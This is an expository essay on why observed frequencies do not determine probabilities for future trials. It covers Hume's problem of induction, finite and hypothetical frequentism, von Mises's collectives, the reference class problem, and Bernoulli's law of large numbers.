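# Why observed frequencies do not give the probability of future trials, and what can justify such a probability

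## The question: from N past trials to the next M

Predictive inference is the step from the results of past trials to a probability for future trials. For example, if an experiment has succeeded in each of its first ten trials, how probable is it that the next ten will all succeed? The trials could be test firings of an engine or draws from a bag of coloured balls. Anyone who answers with a number has used something besides the ten results. The problem is to identify what else they used and whether it is justified.

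In the general form of the question, an event has happened r times in N trials, and nobody knows beforehand how frequent it is in the whole population of cases. The question is how probable it is that the event will happen s times in the next M trials. In the example, all four numbers are ten. Karl Pearson, the leading British statistician of the time, posed this question in a 1920 *Biometrika* paper, *The Fundamental Problem of Practical Statistics*. The lack of prior knowledge makes the problem hard. Someone who already knew the frequency in the population, and knew that the new trials were random draws from it, would need only a textbook calculation.

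Before Pearson, Condorcet had called a version of the problem the most fundamental in the calculus of probabilities when he introduced Laplace's 1774 paper on the subject (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). Pearson's paper did not settle the problem. Two years later, Fisher (1922) opened *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* by citing Pearson's paper as an example of the state of the field: one eminent statistician had published what purported to be a general proof of Bayes' postulate (the assumption that, before any trials, all possible success rates are equally probable), and another, equally eminent, thought the proof rested on a relation that was "hardly supposable".

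### Three quantities under one name

Fisher blamed part of the trouble on "a purely verbal confusion". Statisticians used the same name, such as "mean" or "standard deviation", for both the true value and their estimate of it. The word "probability" can cause the same confusion, and it can mean three different things when applied to future trials.

The observed fraction is r/N, the number of successes divided by the number of trials. In the example it is 10/10, or 1. It is a fact about past trials, and calculating it requires no theory of probability.

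The limiting relative frequency is the value that the fraction of successes approaches as an actual or imagined series of trials continues without end. Fisher defined probability in this way. By his definition, a probability of one-sixth for throwing a five meant that exactly one-sixth of a hypothetical infinite population of throws would be fives, with the die always in its original condition. It did not mean that exactly one throw in any six, or exactly a million in any six million, would be a five. Real dice wear out, so the population exists only in thought, as Fisher openly acknowledged. Nobody has ever observed a limiting relative frequency, and after ten successes in ten trials it might be 1, 0.99 or 0.8.

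The predictive probability is a probability for the outcomes of specified future trials, given the record so far. The trials must be specified because the probability that trials eleven to twenty all succeed is usually smaller than the probability that the eleventh succeeds.

The observed fraction, the limiting relative frequency and the predictive probability can differ widely. Suppose a biased coin would land heads 90% of the time over an endless series of tosses, and it has just landed heads ten times in a row. The observed fraction of heads is 1, and the limiting relative frequency is 0.9. For someone who knows the limiting relative frequency, the predictive probability of ten more heads is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. But the question is about the predictive probability for someone who has seen only the ten tosses and does not know the limiting relative frequency.

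### Two steps to justify

The usual way to forecast the next M trials from the record of the past N has two steps. The first, inverse inference, is to infer the long-run success rate from the record. The second, direct inference, is to use that rate to calculate probabilities for the next M trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* illustrates both with an urn of white and black balls, from which someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back before drawing again. If 60% of the balls are white, the probability of white on one draw is 0.6 and the probability of two whites in two draws is 0.36. In general, if the success rate is p, the probability of s successes in M trials is the number of ways of choosing which s of the M trials succeed, multiplied by p^s × (1 − p)^(M − s). Eighteenth-century mathematicians were already good at this kind of direct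 inference, since gamblers need it when they know the probabilities for their dice. Inverse inference is needed when nobody knows the proportion of white balls and the draws are the only evidence about it.

The formula holds for trials that are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every trial has the same probabilities and no trial affects another. Tosses of one coin are the standard example. The coin doesn't change between tosses and earlier tosses don't affect later ones, so a head followed by a tail has probability p × (1 − p) anywhere in the series. Someone who knows p, and knows that the tosses are IID, will still give heads probability p on the eleventh toss after seeing ten heads in a row. Past tosses can change the probability someone gives to the next toss only if that person is uncertain about p or about whether the tosses are IID.

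For IID trials, the probability of ten successes in ten trials depends on the success rate as follows:

| Long-run success rate | Probability of ten successes in ten trials |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% |

The right-hand column gives both the probability that a given rate would have produced the record and the forecast that rate implies for the next ten trials. A rate of 0.5 fits the record badly. But a rate of 0.8 would produce such a record about one time in nine, so the record does not rule it out, and rates from 0.8 upwards give forecasts ranging from 11% to certainty. Ten trials alone are too few to choose among these rates, so the forecast depends heavily on the inverse step from the record to the rate.

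The direct step makes its own assumption, that the next ten trials have the same success rate as the trials behind the record. This is easy to overlook because it is so nearly true in games of chance. Cournot made the condition explicit in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843, English translation 2019). If an event has happened n times in m trials, nobody should expect exactly the same fraction in a new series. But if the chance has not changed between the two series, one can calculate the probability that the two fractions differ by no more than a chosen amount. Cournot also treated a large difference between the fractions as evidence that the chance had changed. That check needs the results of the second series, so a person who has to make the forecast today can only assume that the chance will stay the same, or give some other reason for thinking so.

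### When order does not matter

IID is a strong assumption, and a weaker one, exchangeability, is often enough. Trials are exchangeable if the probability of a series of outcomes does not depend on their order. Zabell formalizes this by coding each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and requiring every rearrangement of a string of ones and zeros to have the same probability.

Draws from an urn can be exchangeable without being IID. An urn holds two white balls and one black ball, and we draw all three at random, this time without putting any back. The probability of white, white, black is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3. The probability of white, black, white is also 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/3, and that of black, white, white is 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 1/3. The order makes no difference, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a white ball on the first draw lowers the probability of white on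 the second from 2/3 to 1/2.

Every IID series is exchangeable, since multiplying probabilities in any order gives the same product. A machine that wears out produces a series that is neither IID nor exchangeable, because two successes followed by a failure are more probable than a failure followed by two successes. Someone who knows this has good reason to care whether the recorded successes came early or late. Ten successes in ten trials have only one possible order, so the record in the running example shows no sign of wear. But the assumption must also cover trials eleven to twenty, for which there is no record.

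### What the axioms leave open

Probability theory does not by itself supply the missing number. Its standard axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, are that no probability is negative, that the probability that some outcome occurs is 1, and that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of A given B is defined as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B, provided that B's probability is not zero. These rules let us calculate new probabilities from given ones, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) emphasises, they do not fix any probabilities to begin with, except 1 for what must happen and 0 for what cannot.

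In the running example, we want the probability that the next ten trials succeed given that the first ten did. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals the probability that all twenty succeed divided by the probability that the first ten do, with both judged before the first trial. The probability axioms require only that the numerator be no larger than the denominator.

So the ratio can be anything from 0 to 1. If the trials are tosses of a coin known to be fair, it is 1/1024. If a hidden switch makes either every trial a success or every trial a failure, with probability one-half each, the numerator and denominator are both one-half and the ratio is 1. For a device certain to burn out after its tenth use, it is 0. Laplace's assumption that all success rates are initially equally probable gives 11/21, or about 52%. Each of these assignments obeys the axioms of probability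 and allows ten successes in ten trials.

The axioms do rule out some combinations of probabilities. To be consistent, a person who assigns a probability of 52% to ten more successes must assign 48% to at least one failure in those trials, and at least 52% to success on the eleventh trial. These constraints are useful, but they don't determine whether 52% is the right probability to start from.

### Hume's problem

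David Hume asked in 1739, and again in 1748, what reasoning could lead from observed cases to unobserved ones. In a well-known example, bread has nourished people so far, and they expect the next loaf to do the same. Hume held that such an inference relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, now usually called the uniformity principle, and he looked for an argument to support it.

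Pure reasoning cannot justify predicting future trials from past ones, because it establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and, as Hume wrote, "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". For example, we can conceive of an engine that fires ten times and then never again. The remaining option is to argue from experience, but that argument is circular. Nature has been uniform so far, and predictions from past to future have mostly come true, but concluding that they will keep coming true assumes that past regularities will continue. Hume called this "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

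A larger record does not avoid this problem. Suppose the experimenter has notebooks on hundreds of earlier experiments, and nearly all of those that began with ten successes went on to ten more. The experimenter would be right to consult them, but using them assumes that the present experiment will go the way the earlier ones did. This is the same inference again, with experiments in place of trials.

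One reply is that Hume asked for too much. Even if pure reasoning cannot prove that the next trial will succeed, it might prove that success is probable. This is a strong answer to a demand for certainty, and it is why the problem of induction became a problem about probability. But it also faces the difficulty about the axioms. A calculation that ends in a probability has to begin from probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers now think these starting probabilities bring in empirical assumptions.

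Scholars disagree about how sceptical Hume meant to be. On the traditional reading, his argument shows that inductive inferences have no justification. Don Garrett and David Owen read it as a psychological claim that people do not form inductive beliefs by reasoning. Hume attributed these beliefs to custom or habit, and he never suggested that people should give them up. On either reading, the ten successes in the running example and logic are not enough to give a probability for the next ten trials.

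### What the number could be a probability of

Whoever supplies the missing assumption also has to decide what the resulting number describes. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. One traditional way to measure it is by betting. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that the next ten trials will all succeed would regard 80 pence as a fair price, to buy or to sell, for a ticket that pays £1 if they do. A prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns to the possible success rates before seeing the data. An engineer who has tested a hundred engines of the same make and a visitor who has never seen one would have different priors, even if they then watched the same ten firings.

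There are several main interpretations of probability, and they divide roughly into those that concern evidence or belief and those that concern the physical world:

- The classical interpretation, which Laplace championed, shares probability equally among the possible cases when the evidence favours none of them.
- On the logical interpretation, a probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, and one can find it in principle by reasoning alone.
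- The evidential interpretation keeps the idea of objective support but drops the claim that logic fixes its degree.
- For subjectivists, a probability is the credence of a suitably rational person, and two such people may differ.
- According to the propensity interpretation, it is a physical tendency of an experimental set-up to produce a given outcome.
- Best-system accounts look to the simplest and most informative overall description of the world's history, and take the probabilities to be whatever that description contains.
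- The frequency interpretation identifies the probability of success with the fraction of successes in a series of trials, either an actual finite series or an endless imagined one.

The frequency interpretation appeals to anyone who starts with a record of ten trials, because the record is itself a frequency. The step from the data to a probability therefore seems as small as it could be.

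## Why a frequency, finite or infinite, implies nothing about the next trials

Frequentists disagree about which trials to count. Finite frequentism defines the probability of an outcome as the fraction of cases with that outcome in a finite reference class, the set of actual trials or cases being counted. Hypothetical frequentism defines it as the outcome's limiting relative frequency in an endless series of trials. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger, 2022) takes both definitions from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who published fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in 1997 and fifteen against hypothetical frequentism in 2009.

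### Counting actual trials

To apply finite frequentism to the running example, we first have to choose a class. If the class is the ten past trials, the probability of success is 10/10, or 1. It would still be 1 if trials eleven to twenty all failed, so a probability of 1 in this sense does not make success on the eleventh trial certain or even likely. Anyone who gives the eleventh trial a probability of 1 because the first ten succeeded is using the straight rule, which takes the observed fraction as the probability of success on the next trial and is not part of the finite frequentist definition.

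Suppose instead that the class also includes the next ten trials. If s of them succeed, the probability is (10 + s)/20, which ranges from 0.5 if they all fail to 1 if they all succeed. We can't find out which value is correct until we have the results we wanted to predict.

A longer record narrows the range of possible overall frequencies but does not help predict the next trials. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, the frequency of success over the first 1,010 trials must lie between 0.990 and 1. This range is narrow only because the next ten trials are such a small part of the 1,010. All ten could fail and the frequency would still be 0.990.

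We can also treat each block of ten trials as a single case and ask for the probability that all ten trials in the next block succeed. The first block was a complete success and nobody has seen the second, so the frequency of complete success is either 1/2 or 1. If the class contains only the second block, the frequency is 0 or 1. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) quotes the philosopher Adam La Caze on the simplest version of this difficulty, in which someone tosses a coin only once and it lands heads. A finite frequentist then has to say that the probability of heads was 1.

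Hájek's verdict, which Steeger quotes, is "good methodology, bad analysis". Counting outcomes is a sensible way to estimate a probability, but the count is not itself the probability. This suggests treating the record of outcomes as evidence about something larger, most obviously the limiting relative frequency.

### Any beginning can lead to any limit

Take any record of N outcomes, with r successes, and any number L from 0 to 1. We can always continue the record so that the fraction of successes approaches L. After k further trials, let the number of new successes be kL, rounded down to a whole number. This total rises by either 0 or 1 with each trial, so it settles whether each new trial is a success or a failure. The fraction of successes in the whole series is then

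(r + kL rounded down) / (N + k).

The numerator differs from L × (N + k) by less than N + 1, because r differs from LN by at most N and the rounding removes less than 1. The fraction therefore differs from L by less than (N + 1)/(N + k), which shrinks to zero as k grows.

For example, a sequence that starts with ten straight successes can still have a limiting frequency of 0.3. If 30% of the later trials succeed, the overall fraction is 13/20, or 0.65, after ten more trials. It is 40/110, or 0.364, after 100 more and 310/1,010, or 0.307, after 1,000 more. After 100,000 more it is 0.3001, so the first ten successes barely affect it.

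The same construction shows that the limit does not constrain the next M trials. We can append any of their 2^M possible results to the record, then continue the combined string of N + M outcomes so that its frequency tends to any limit we like. In the running example, the next ten trials have 1,024 possible results, and all of them are compatible with every limit from 0 to 1. Even a limit of 1 allows ten failures in a row. If ten successes are followed by ten failures and then by successes forever, the fraction of successes is 0.99 after 1,000 trials and 0.99999 after a million.

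So the record does not determine the limit, nor the limit the next ten results. Under finite frequentism, the probability depends on the results we are trying to predict. The limit does not depend on those results, so knowing it rules out no possible sequence of them.

A limiting frequency alone doesn't make such series improbable, because it gives no string of outcomes a probability. If the trials are IID and the success rate is 0.9, ten straight failures have a probability of one in ten billion, but that calculation relies on the IID assumption, which does give every string a probability. A frequentist could say that "improbable" means "rare in an endless series of blocks of ten", but that is a claim about another limit, and it implies nothing about the next block, which is one early member of that series. The law of large numbers doesn't help either, because it also starts from probabilities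 for strings of outcomes.

A limit also does not determine how quickly the fraction of successes approaches it. Hubert illustrates this with three sequences that all shrink to zero: 1/n, 1/ln(n) and 1/ln(ln(n)), where ln is the natural logarithm. At the millionth term, the first is 0.000001, the second about 0.072 and the third about 0.38. The gap between a fraction of successes and its limit could shrink as slowly as the third.

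The relative frequency may not even have a limit. One of Hájek's examples is a coin that lands heads once and tails once, then heads twice and tails twice, then four times each, and so on, with the runs doubling in length. The fraction of heads is 1/2 after each run of tails and rises to about 2/3 by the end of each long run of heads, so it never converges. Nobody could rule out such a pattern after seeing ten tosses, or ten million, so a frequentist who talks about "the" limit has already assumed something about the rest of the series.

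### Von Mises's collectives

Richard von Mises, the mathematician who gave the limit view its best-known form, did not accept every convergent series as a basis for probability. The theory's only aim, wrote von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, was to describe "mass phenomena and repetitive events" such as games of chance. He called the series that interested him collectives. As Steeger sets out the definition, an infinite sequence of outcomes is a collective if it meets two conditions:

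- Convergence: the relative frequency of each outcome approaches a limit.
- Randomness: the limit stays the same in any subsequence that an admissible rule picks out.

An admissible rule is roughly one that a gambler could use to decide when to bet. It might pick every odd-numbered toss, or every toss that follows two tails, but it cannot use the result of the toss it is picking. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, repeated forever, has a limiting frequency of 1/2 for heads but is not a collective, because a gambler who bets on heads at every odd-numbered toss always wins.

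Mathematicians spent decades on what "admissible" should mean. Alonzo Church proposed that a rule is admissible if a computer could follow it. Abraham Wald proved that if the rules and outcomes are countable (can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), collectives exist for any probabilities one chooses. Jean Ville then found that for any countable set of rules there is a collective for a fair coin in which, from some point on, the fraction of heads approaches 1/2 only from above. As Steeger explains, a gambler could exploit this sequence by always betting on heads. These results matter for the theory of randomness, but even a perfect definition of admissibility would imply nothing about the next ten trials.

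Suppose a collective has a limiting frequency of success of 0.5, and we replace its first twenty members with ten successes followed by ten failures. The limit is still 0.5, because the change alters the frequency in the first n trials by at most 20/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The new sequence is also still random. A rule that depends only on the position of a trial picks the same positions in both sequences, so the two selections differ in at most twenty places and have the same limiting frequency.

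Rules that depend on earlier outcomes need a longer argument, because changing the first twenty outcomes can change which later trials they pick. Suppose S is such a rule and picks an infinite subsequence from the new sequence. We can define an amended rule that goes through the original sequence but follows S as if the first twenty outcomes were the new ones. It picks the same positions from the original sequence as S picks from the new one. A computer that can follow S can also follow the amended rule, because it only has to store twenty more outcomes, so the amended rule is also admissible on Church's definition. Since the original sequence is a collective, the frequency in the amended rule's selection has a limit of 0.5. The selection S makes from the new sequence differs from that one in at most twenty places, so it has the same limit.

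We could have replaced a billion members instead of twenty. The randomness condition rules out betting systems that work forever, but it allows any finite run.

Von Mises did not think the theory should answer questions about particular trials, so this would not have troubled him. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, he applied the word "probability" only to events that belong to an infinite sequence of the right kind. Hubert quotes his remark that the probability of winning a battle "has no place in our theory". Von Mises compared asking for such a probability to using the physicist's concept of work to calculate the work an actor does in reciting a part.

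For von Mises, one task of the theory was to relate a sequence of single games to the sequence made up of sets of those games. If the limiting frequency of success in a collective is 0.9, then among successive blocks of ten trials, the limiting frequency of blocks in which every trial succeeds is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The direct calculation for IID trials gives the same figure. But he took this figure to describe the infinite sequence of blocks, not to determine whether every trial in the next block would succeed.

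The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti objected that limits never appear in real observations. Von Mises had replied that every science faces a gap between its idealised theory and the facts. De Finetti answered that the comparison fails because a perfectly exact theory in another science would predict exactly what happens, whereas probability theory, however exact, still "obliges us to admit the possibility of all frequencies". Hubert, who defends a form of frequentism, agrees with de Finetti. The construction above also supports de Finetti, because even the exact limit doesn't allow the frequentist to forecast the next trials.

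### Salmon's problem of the short run

If a probability describes only an endless series, it is unclear why anyone should consult it before making a decision. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher sympathetic to frequentism, took up this problem in *The short run* (1955). He wrote that the whole significance of the theory of probability depends on solving it, since otherwise we cannot say why knowing probabilities is useful.

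Salmon credited the American philosopher Charles Peirce with first seeing how hard the problem is. Peirce imagined a man who must choose one of two packs and draw a single card from it. One pack has twenty-five red cards and one black, and the other has twenty-five black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. Obviously he should draw from the mostly red pack. But he will never draw again, so he cannot justify the choice by what would happen in a long series of draws.

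Salmon then applied the same approach to predictive inference, which he described as predicting an unobserved finite sample from an observed one. His procedure was to estimate the long-run probability from the observed sample and then predict that the frequency in the new sample will be close enough to it for practical purposes. This requires one rule for finding the long-run value and another for applying it to a short run, which are the inverse and direct steps of section 1. Salmon was clear that each rule needs its own justification. *The short run* defended the second rule on the assumption that we already know the long-run value.

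Neither rule follows from the definition of a limit. Salmon's procedure also doesn't give the probability of ten successes in the next ten trials. If the long-run frequency is 0.9, the second rule predicts roughly nine successes, and eight, nine or ten might all count as close enough. To get a probability of 35% for ten successes, we would also have to assume that the trials are independent.

### Which frequency?

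So far we have assumed that everybody knows which series the next trial belongs to. In practice it belongs to many, and their frequencies usually differ. This is the reference class problem. Hubert points out that frequentists themselves raised it as an objection to giving probabilities to single events. In the nineteenth century, John Venn used the example of how likely a fifty-year-old man called John Smith was to live to sixty-one.

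Von Mises gave the example of men who had taken out life insurance before the age of forty, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium. A fraction of 0.011 of them died in their forty-first year. He held that this figure was a property of the group and not of any particular man in it.

Suppose that the group had 10,000 men, so that 110 of them died, and that Mr X is a farmer who smokes. The invented breakdown below shows what difference the class makes.

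| Class to which Mr X belongs | Men | Deaths in the year | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All insured men in the group | 10,000 | 110 | 0.011 |
| Smokers | 2,000 | 50 | 0.025 |
| Farmers | 1,000 | 5 | 0.005 |
| Farmers who smoke | 200 | 2 | 0.010 |

All four frequencies are correct, and the highest is five times the lowest. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class with enough data. Here that would be farmers who smoke, but that class had only two deaths, and one more would have raised the frequency from 0.010 to 0.015. We could narrow the class further by adding Mr X's weight, family history and town, until he was its only member. Its frequency would then be 0 or 1, and nobody would know which until the year ended.

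The choice of class also matters to an insurer that wants to know how many of its thousands of policyholders will die next year, even if it doesn't care about Mr X in particular. Suppose it insures another 10,000 men, of whom 40% smoke instead of 20%. If smokers and non-smokers die at the same rates as before, there will be 145 deaths instead of 110. The overall frequency of 0.011 was accurate for last year's men, but the insurer would be wrong to assume that next year's men belong to the same class in every way that affects the death rate.

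The same difficulty arises for the engine that has fired successfully ten times. Its eleventh firing belongs to the classes of all firings of that engine, all firings of engines of that make, and all eleventh firings. The record contains ten members of the first class and none of the third.

In an infinite class, the limiting frequency can also depend on the order of the cases. If a series contains infinitely many successes and infinitely many failures, we can rearrange it to repeat two successes and one failure, which gives successes a limiting frequency of 2/3. Repeating nine successes and one failure gives 0.9. Both arrangements use every outcome exactly once. Hubert answers that physics gives the cases a natural order, their order in time. That seems right for repeated firings of one engine or tosses of one coin, but insured men have no such obvious order.

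Hájek has argued that almost every interpretation of probability, not just frequentism, has its own reference class problem. The exceptions, in his view, are theories that explain too little about what probabilities are to guide anyone's beliefs. This is a fair defence of frequentism, but it doesn't help the insurer choose which row of the table to use.

### Hájek's other objections

Many of Hájek's thirty arguments concern the mathematics of frequencies and have little to do with forecasting. For example, a finite frequency is always a ratio of whole numbers, so it can never equal an irrational probability. Several of the other arguments are relevant to forecasting.

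One objection to limiting frequencies is that they are unknowable, since someone would have to watch forever to see one. Steeger replies that instantaneous velocity is also a limit, and that we measure it well enough by dividing finite distances by finite times. This reply works if we only want to describe what has happened. But a speedometer reading also describes the last moment, not the next one. A driver can use it to predict where the car will be in a second because the driver knows that cars don't change speed very abruptly. A forecast from ten trials needs similar knowledge about the experiment.

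Hájek also denies that there is any fact about how the imagined trials would turn out. Suppose someone tosses a coin once, it lands heads, and nobody tosses it again. He says that to insist on a definite answer about how a second toss would have landed is "to misunderstand chance". In our example the next ten trials will take place, so there will be a fact about them. But the limiting frequency depends on infinitely many later trials, nearly all of them imaginary. To get from the actual record to the limit, a frequentist has to assume something about how the imaginary trials would go.

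A weaker objection is that a fair coin might land heads forever. Hájek argues that such a coin would have a limiting frequency of 1 but a probability of 1/2, so the two cannot be the same thing. But a convinced frequentist will say that the coin was not fair. The construction with arbitrary beginnings and limits is stronger because it doesn't rely on an intuition about what "fair" means.

For prediction, perhaps the most important objection to hypothetical frequentism is that it reverses the order of explanation. We want a probability to explain why a long series of trials turns out as it does. If the engine fired ten times because it is well made, its good construction is also a reason to expect the next ten firings to succeed. A limiting frequency cannot explain the outcomes in this way, because it only summarizes them. Some philosophers therefore prefer to think of probability as a propensity,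 a physical tendency of the set-up. Steeger accepts that his own form of frequentism does not explain why frequencies are stable, and says it isn't meant to.

Finally, not all trials are IID. Hájek describes a darts player who keeps aiming at the bullseye. The player improves with practice, and a run of hits may bring confidence or nerves. Steeger suggests imagining a long series of throws with the player's skill frozen at one moment. This gives the probability of each throw a clear meaning. But forecasting the next ten throws requires knowing how the player's skill will change and how each result will affect the next, and the frozen series leaves out both.

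### What frequentists can say in reply

Hans Reichenbach held that an event's probability is its limiting relative frequency. In *Relative Frequencies* (1977), Bas van Fraassen partly defended this definition but wrote that "It cannot be true". One reason is that limiting frequencies don't add up as probabilities should. In an endless series of days, for example, each day could have its own event, which happens on that day and no other. Each event has a limiting frequency of zero, so these frequencies sum to zero. But on every day one of the events happens, so the frequency of "one or another of them" is 1. Standard probability theory requires the two figures to be equal.

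Nevertheless, van Fraassen thought Reichenbach was right about what scientific theories are for. He showed that, for any theory's probabilities for a countable list of events, some infinite sequence has limiting frequencies equal to the probabilities of all those events. People can describe only countably many events in their language, so they can read the theory's testable content as a claim about frequencies. Accepting a statistical theory then means believing that the actual long-run frequencies of those events will match its probabilities.

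Suppose a theory gives heads a probability of one-half, and a coin lands heads on every toss from now on, forever. For van Fraassen, the theory is then false. Anyone who sees a long run of heads should count it as evidence against the theory, but as long as they accept the theory, they must maintain that the coin will land heads half the time in the long run. This commitment is compatible with any result in the next ten trials, because it concerns only the long run. It also doesn't determine which theory to accept after ten successes. Van Fraassen treats that as a matter of extrapolating from samples, "by induction, if that exists", or by guessing.

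In a footnote, he adds that our actual belief is probably about a very large but finite set, the tosses of all coins. A fixed frequency in a finite set constrains future trials a little. If exactly half of a million tosses land heads and the first ten are all heads, then 499,990 of the remaining 999,990 must be heads, a fraction of 0.499995. This constrains only the remaining tosses as a whole, so the next ten can still fall in any of the 1,024 possible ways.

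Steeger says a limiting frequency can be a good approximate description of a finite set of trials, rather than a description of an infinite series, so using one doesn't require believing in infinitely many tosses. He borrows the philosopher John Norton's distinction between an idealisation, which is a separate system that resembles the real one, and an approximation, which is an inexact description of the real one. For example, a sphere of radius r has a surface area to volume ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero as r grows. Zero is a good approximation of the ratio for a very large sphere, even if no infinite sphere exists.

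On this view, the probability of an outcome in a finite class is a limiting value that lies within a chosen tolerance of the actual frequency. The infinite sequence that defines the limit is chosen by convention, and Steeger says that choosing one gives no knowledge of how the tenth toss will land. The tolerance depends on the purpose. For ordinary coin tosses and a tolerance of 0.05, one-half is a good description. But Persi Diaconis and colleagues found that a tossed coin lands on the side it started on about 51% of the time, and someone who had about a quarter of a million tosses and wanted a tolerance below 0.01 would need to account for that.

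This answers many of Hájek's objections, since the puzzles about infinite series no longer matter. It also makes plain that the frequency is a description. Equally acceptable descriptions of past trials can lead to very different forecasts. With a tolerance of 0.05, any value from 0.95 to 1 is an acceptable description of ten successes in ten trials, but if we treat these values as success rates for the next ten IID trials, the probability of ten more successes ranges from 60% to 100%. Steeger allows someone to choose the limiting value based on a coin's symmetry or its past tosses, but that choice is an inference from evidence to future trials, which the definition of probability does not justify.

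Hubert's view, which he calls typicality frequentism, helps more with prediction because it brings in physics. It starts from a deterministic physical theory, such as Newton's, in which the universe's initial state fixes the result of every coin toss. A result is typical if almost all possible initial states lead to it. The probability of heads is one-half if the toss can physically be repeated without end, the tosses are uncorrelated, and the frequency of heads typically approaches one-half. The frequency in real experiments is close to that, as when John Kerrich got 5,067 heads in 10,000 tosses.

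So Hubert takes the limit, along with the right reference class, from the physical theory rather than from the record. This answers the problem of the inverse step wherever such a theory is available. For a coin, physicists can work out which combinations of speed and spin lead to heads. For most experiments nobody can do the calculation, and Hubert admits that in practice we may have to fall back on incomplete observations from the past. We also need a reason to believe the physical theory and to think that our universe is one of the typical ones, and ten successes cannot establish either of these claims about the world.

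Hubert can only partly justify the direct step. He can say that the frequency in a sufficiently long series will typically be close to the limit, but ten trials are not a long series. For tosses of a fair coin, the inequality he uses to connect finite series with their limits gives no information about whether the frequency in ten tosses will be within 0.1 of one-half. He also can't use the measure of typicality to get a probability of, say, 35% for ten successes, because the measure serves only to separate almost all initial states from almost none. He quotes the physicist Sheldon Goldstein's view that the difference between a measure of 1/2 and one of 3/4 has no meaning. He could define the 35% as the typical frequency, in a long series of blocks, of blocks in which all ten trials succeed, but that returns us to von Mises's endless sequence of blocks. For a single case, such as the next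 block of ten, Hubert thinks we should use a degree of belief instead.

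## What the law of large numbers and random sampling can support

The definitions in the last section do not give the frequentist a probability for the next ten trials. The law of large numbers seems to offer one, because it links probabilities to frequencies in finite series. The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli proved the first version, which was published posthumously in 1713 in *Ars Conjectandi* (The Art of Conjecturing). He wanted a way to infer unknown chances from records of trials, which is the inverse of inferring frequencies from known chances.

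### Bernoulli's theorem

Bernoulli gives the example of an urn with 3,000 white pebbles and 2,000 black ones (translated in Sung 1966, *Translations from James Bernoulli*). Someone who doesn't know these numbers draws from it repeatedly, putting each pebble back. Bernoulli remarked that even the stupidest man knows by instinct that more observations reduce the danger of error. But nobody had shown whether, as the number of draws grows, the probability that the observed ratio is close to the true one keeps rising towards certainty or never exceeds some limit, such as 2/3 or 3/4.

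Let p be the probability of success in each of N IID trials, and let S be the number of successes. Bernoulli proved that for any ε greater than zero, the probability that S/N is within ε of p approaches 1 as N grows. His proof compares the probabilities of the possible values of S, which are largest near Np and fall more and more steeply on both sides. As N grows, the total probability of the values that put S/N within ε of p eventually exceeds the total for all other values by any chosen factor.

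Bernoulli also worked out how many draws are enough. After 25,550 draws, the fraction of white is more than 1,000 times as likely to lie between 29/50 and 31/50 as outside that range. Odds of 10,000 to one require 31,258 draws, and odds of 100,000 to one require 36,966, so each tenfold increase in the odds requires another 5,708 draws. These figures are much higher than necessary. Bolthausen and Wüthrich (2013), in *Bernoulli's Law of Large Numbers*, give the correct number for odds of 1,000 to one as 6,520.

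A modern bound, Hoeffding's inequality, is simpler to use. For N IID trials, the probability that the observed fraction differs from p by ε or more is at most 2 × exp(−2Nε²). This holds for every value of p, so the bound can be used when p is unknown. With 1,000 trials and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2 × exp(−5), or about 1.3%. With ten trials and the same ε, it is about 1.9, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1.

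All these calculations start from p and give probable frequencies. Before the trials, if the observed fraction will probably be within 0.05 of p, then p is probably within 0.05 of whatever fraction is observed, because the distance is the same in both directions. Once the fraction is known, this can be wrong. Suppose someone tosses a coin they know to be fair 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. Before the first toss, the probability that the fraction of heads would differ from p by 0.05 or more was below 1.3%, but after the tosses it certainly differs by 0.1.

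In a preface to Sung's translation, the statistician Arthur Dempster pointed out that Bernoulli never explicitly asked whether the statement stays valid after sampling, when we know the fraction but not p. Fisher thought it does, and he used his "fiducial" argument to try to get probabilities for p from the data without a prior. Dempster thought that Jerzy Neyman's theory of confidence intervals avoids the question.

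The theorem also depends heavily on the IID assumption. In the hidden-switch example from the first section, each trial on its own has a success probability of 0.5, but the fraction of successes is always 0 or 1. The probability that this fraction differs from 0.5 by at least 0.05 is therefore 1, even after a million trials.

### The charge of circularity

If the probability of success is 0.6, the theorem supports only the claim that the fraction of successes in a long series will *probably* be close to 0.6. A frequentist who uses the theorem to explain what a probability is therefore ends up with a definition that contains the word "probably". Spanos (2013), in *A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference*, quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1965 version of this objection. Lindley wrote that a fraction far from the probability is not impossible but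 "merely rather unlikely", and "unlikely" is itself a word about probability.

Replacing "unlikely" with "rare in a long series of such series" only raises the same problem for the series of series, as it did with the blocks of ten in the last section. The strong law of large numbers, which Émile Borel published in 1909, does not avoid this problem either. Under this law, the fraction converges to p in an endless series with probability 1, but an event with probability 1 can still fail to happen. For example, an endless run of tails with a fair coin has probability zero, but the axioms of probability do not rule it out.

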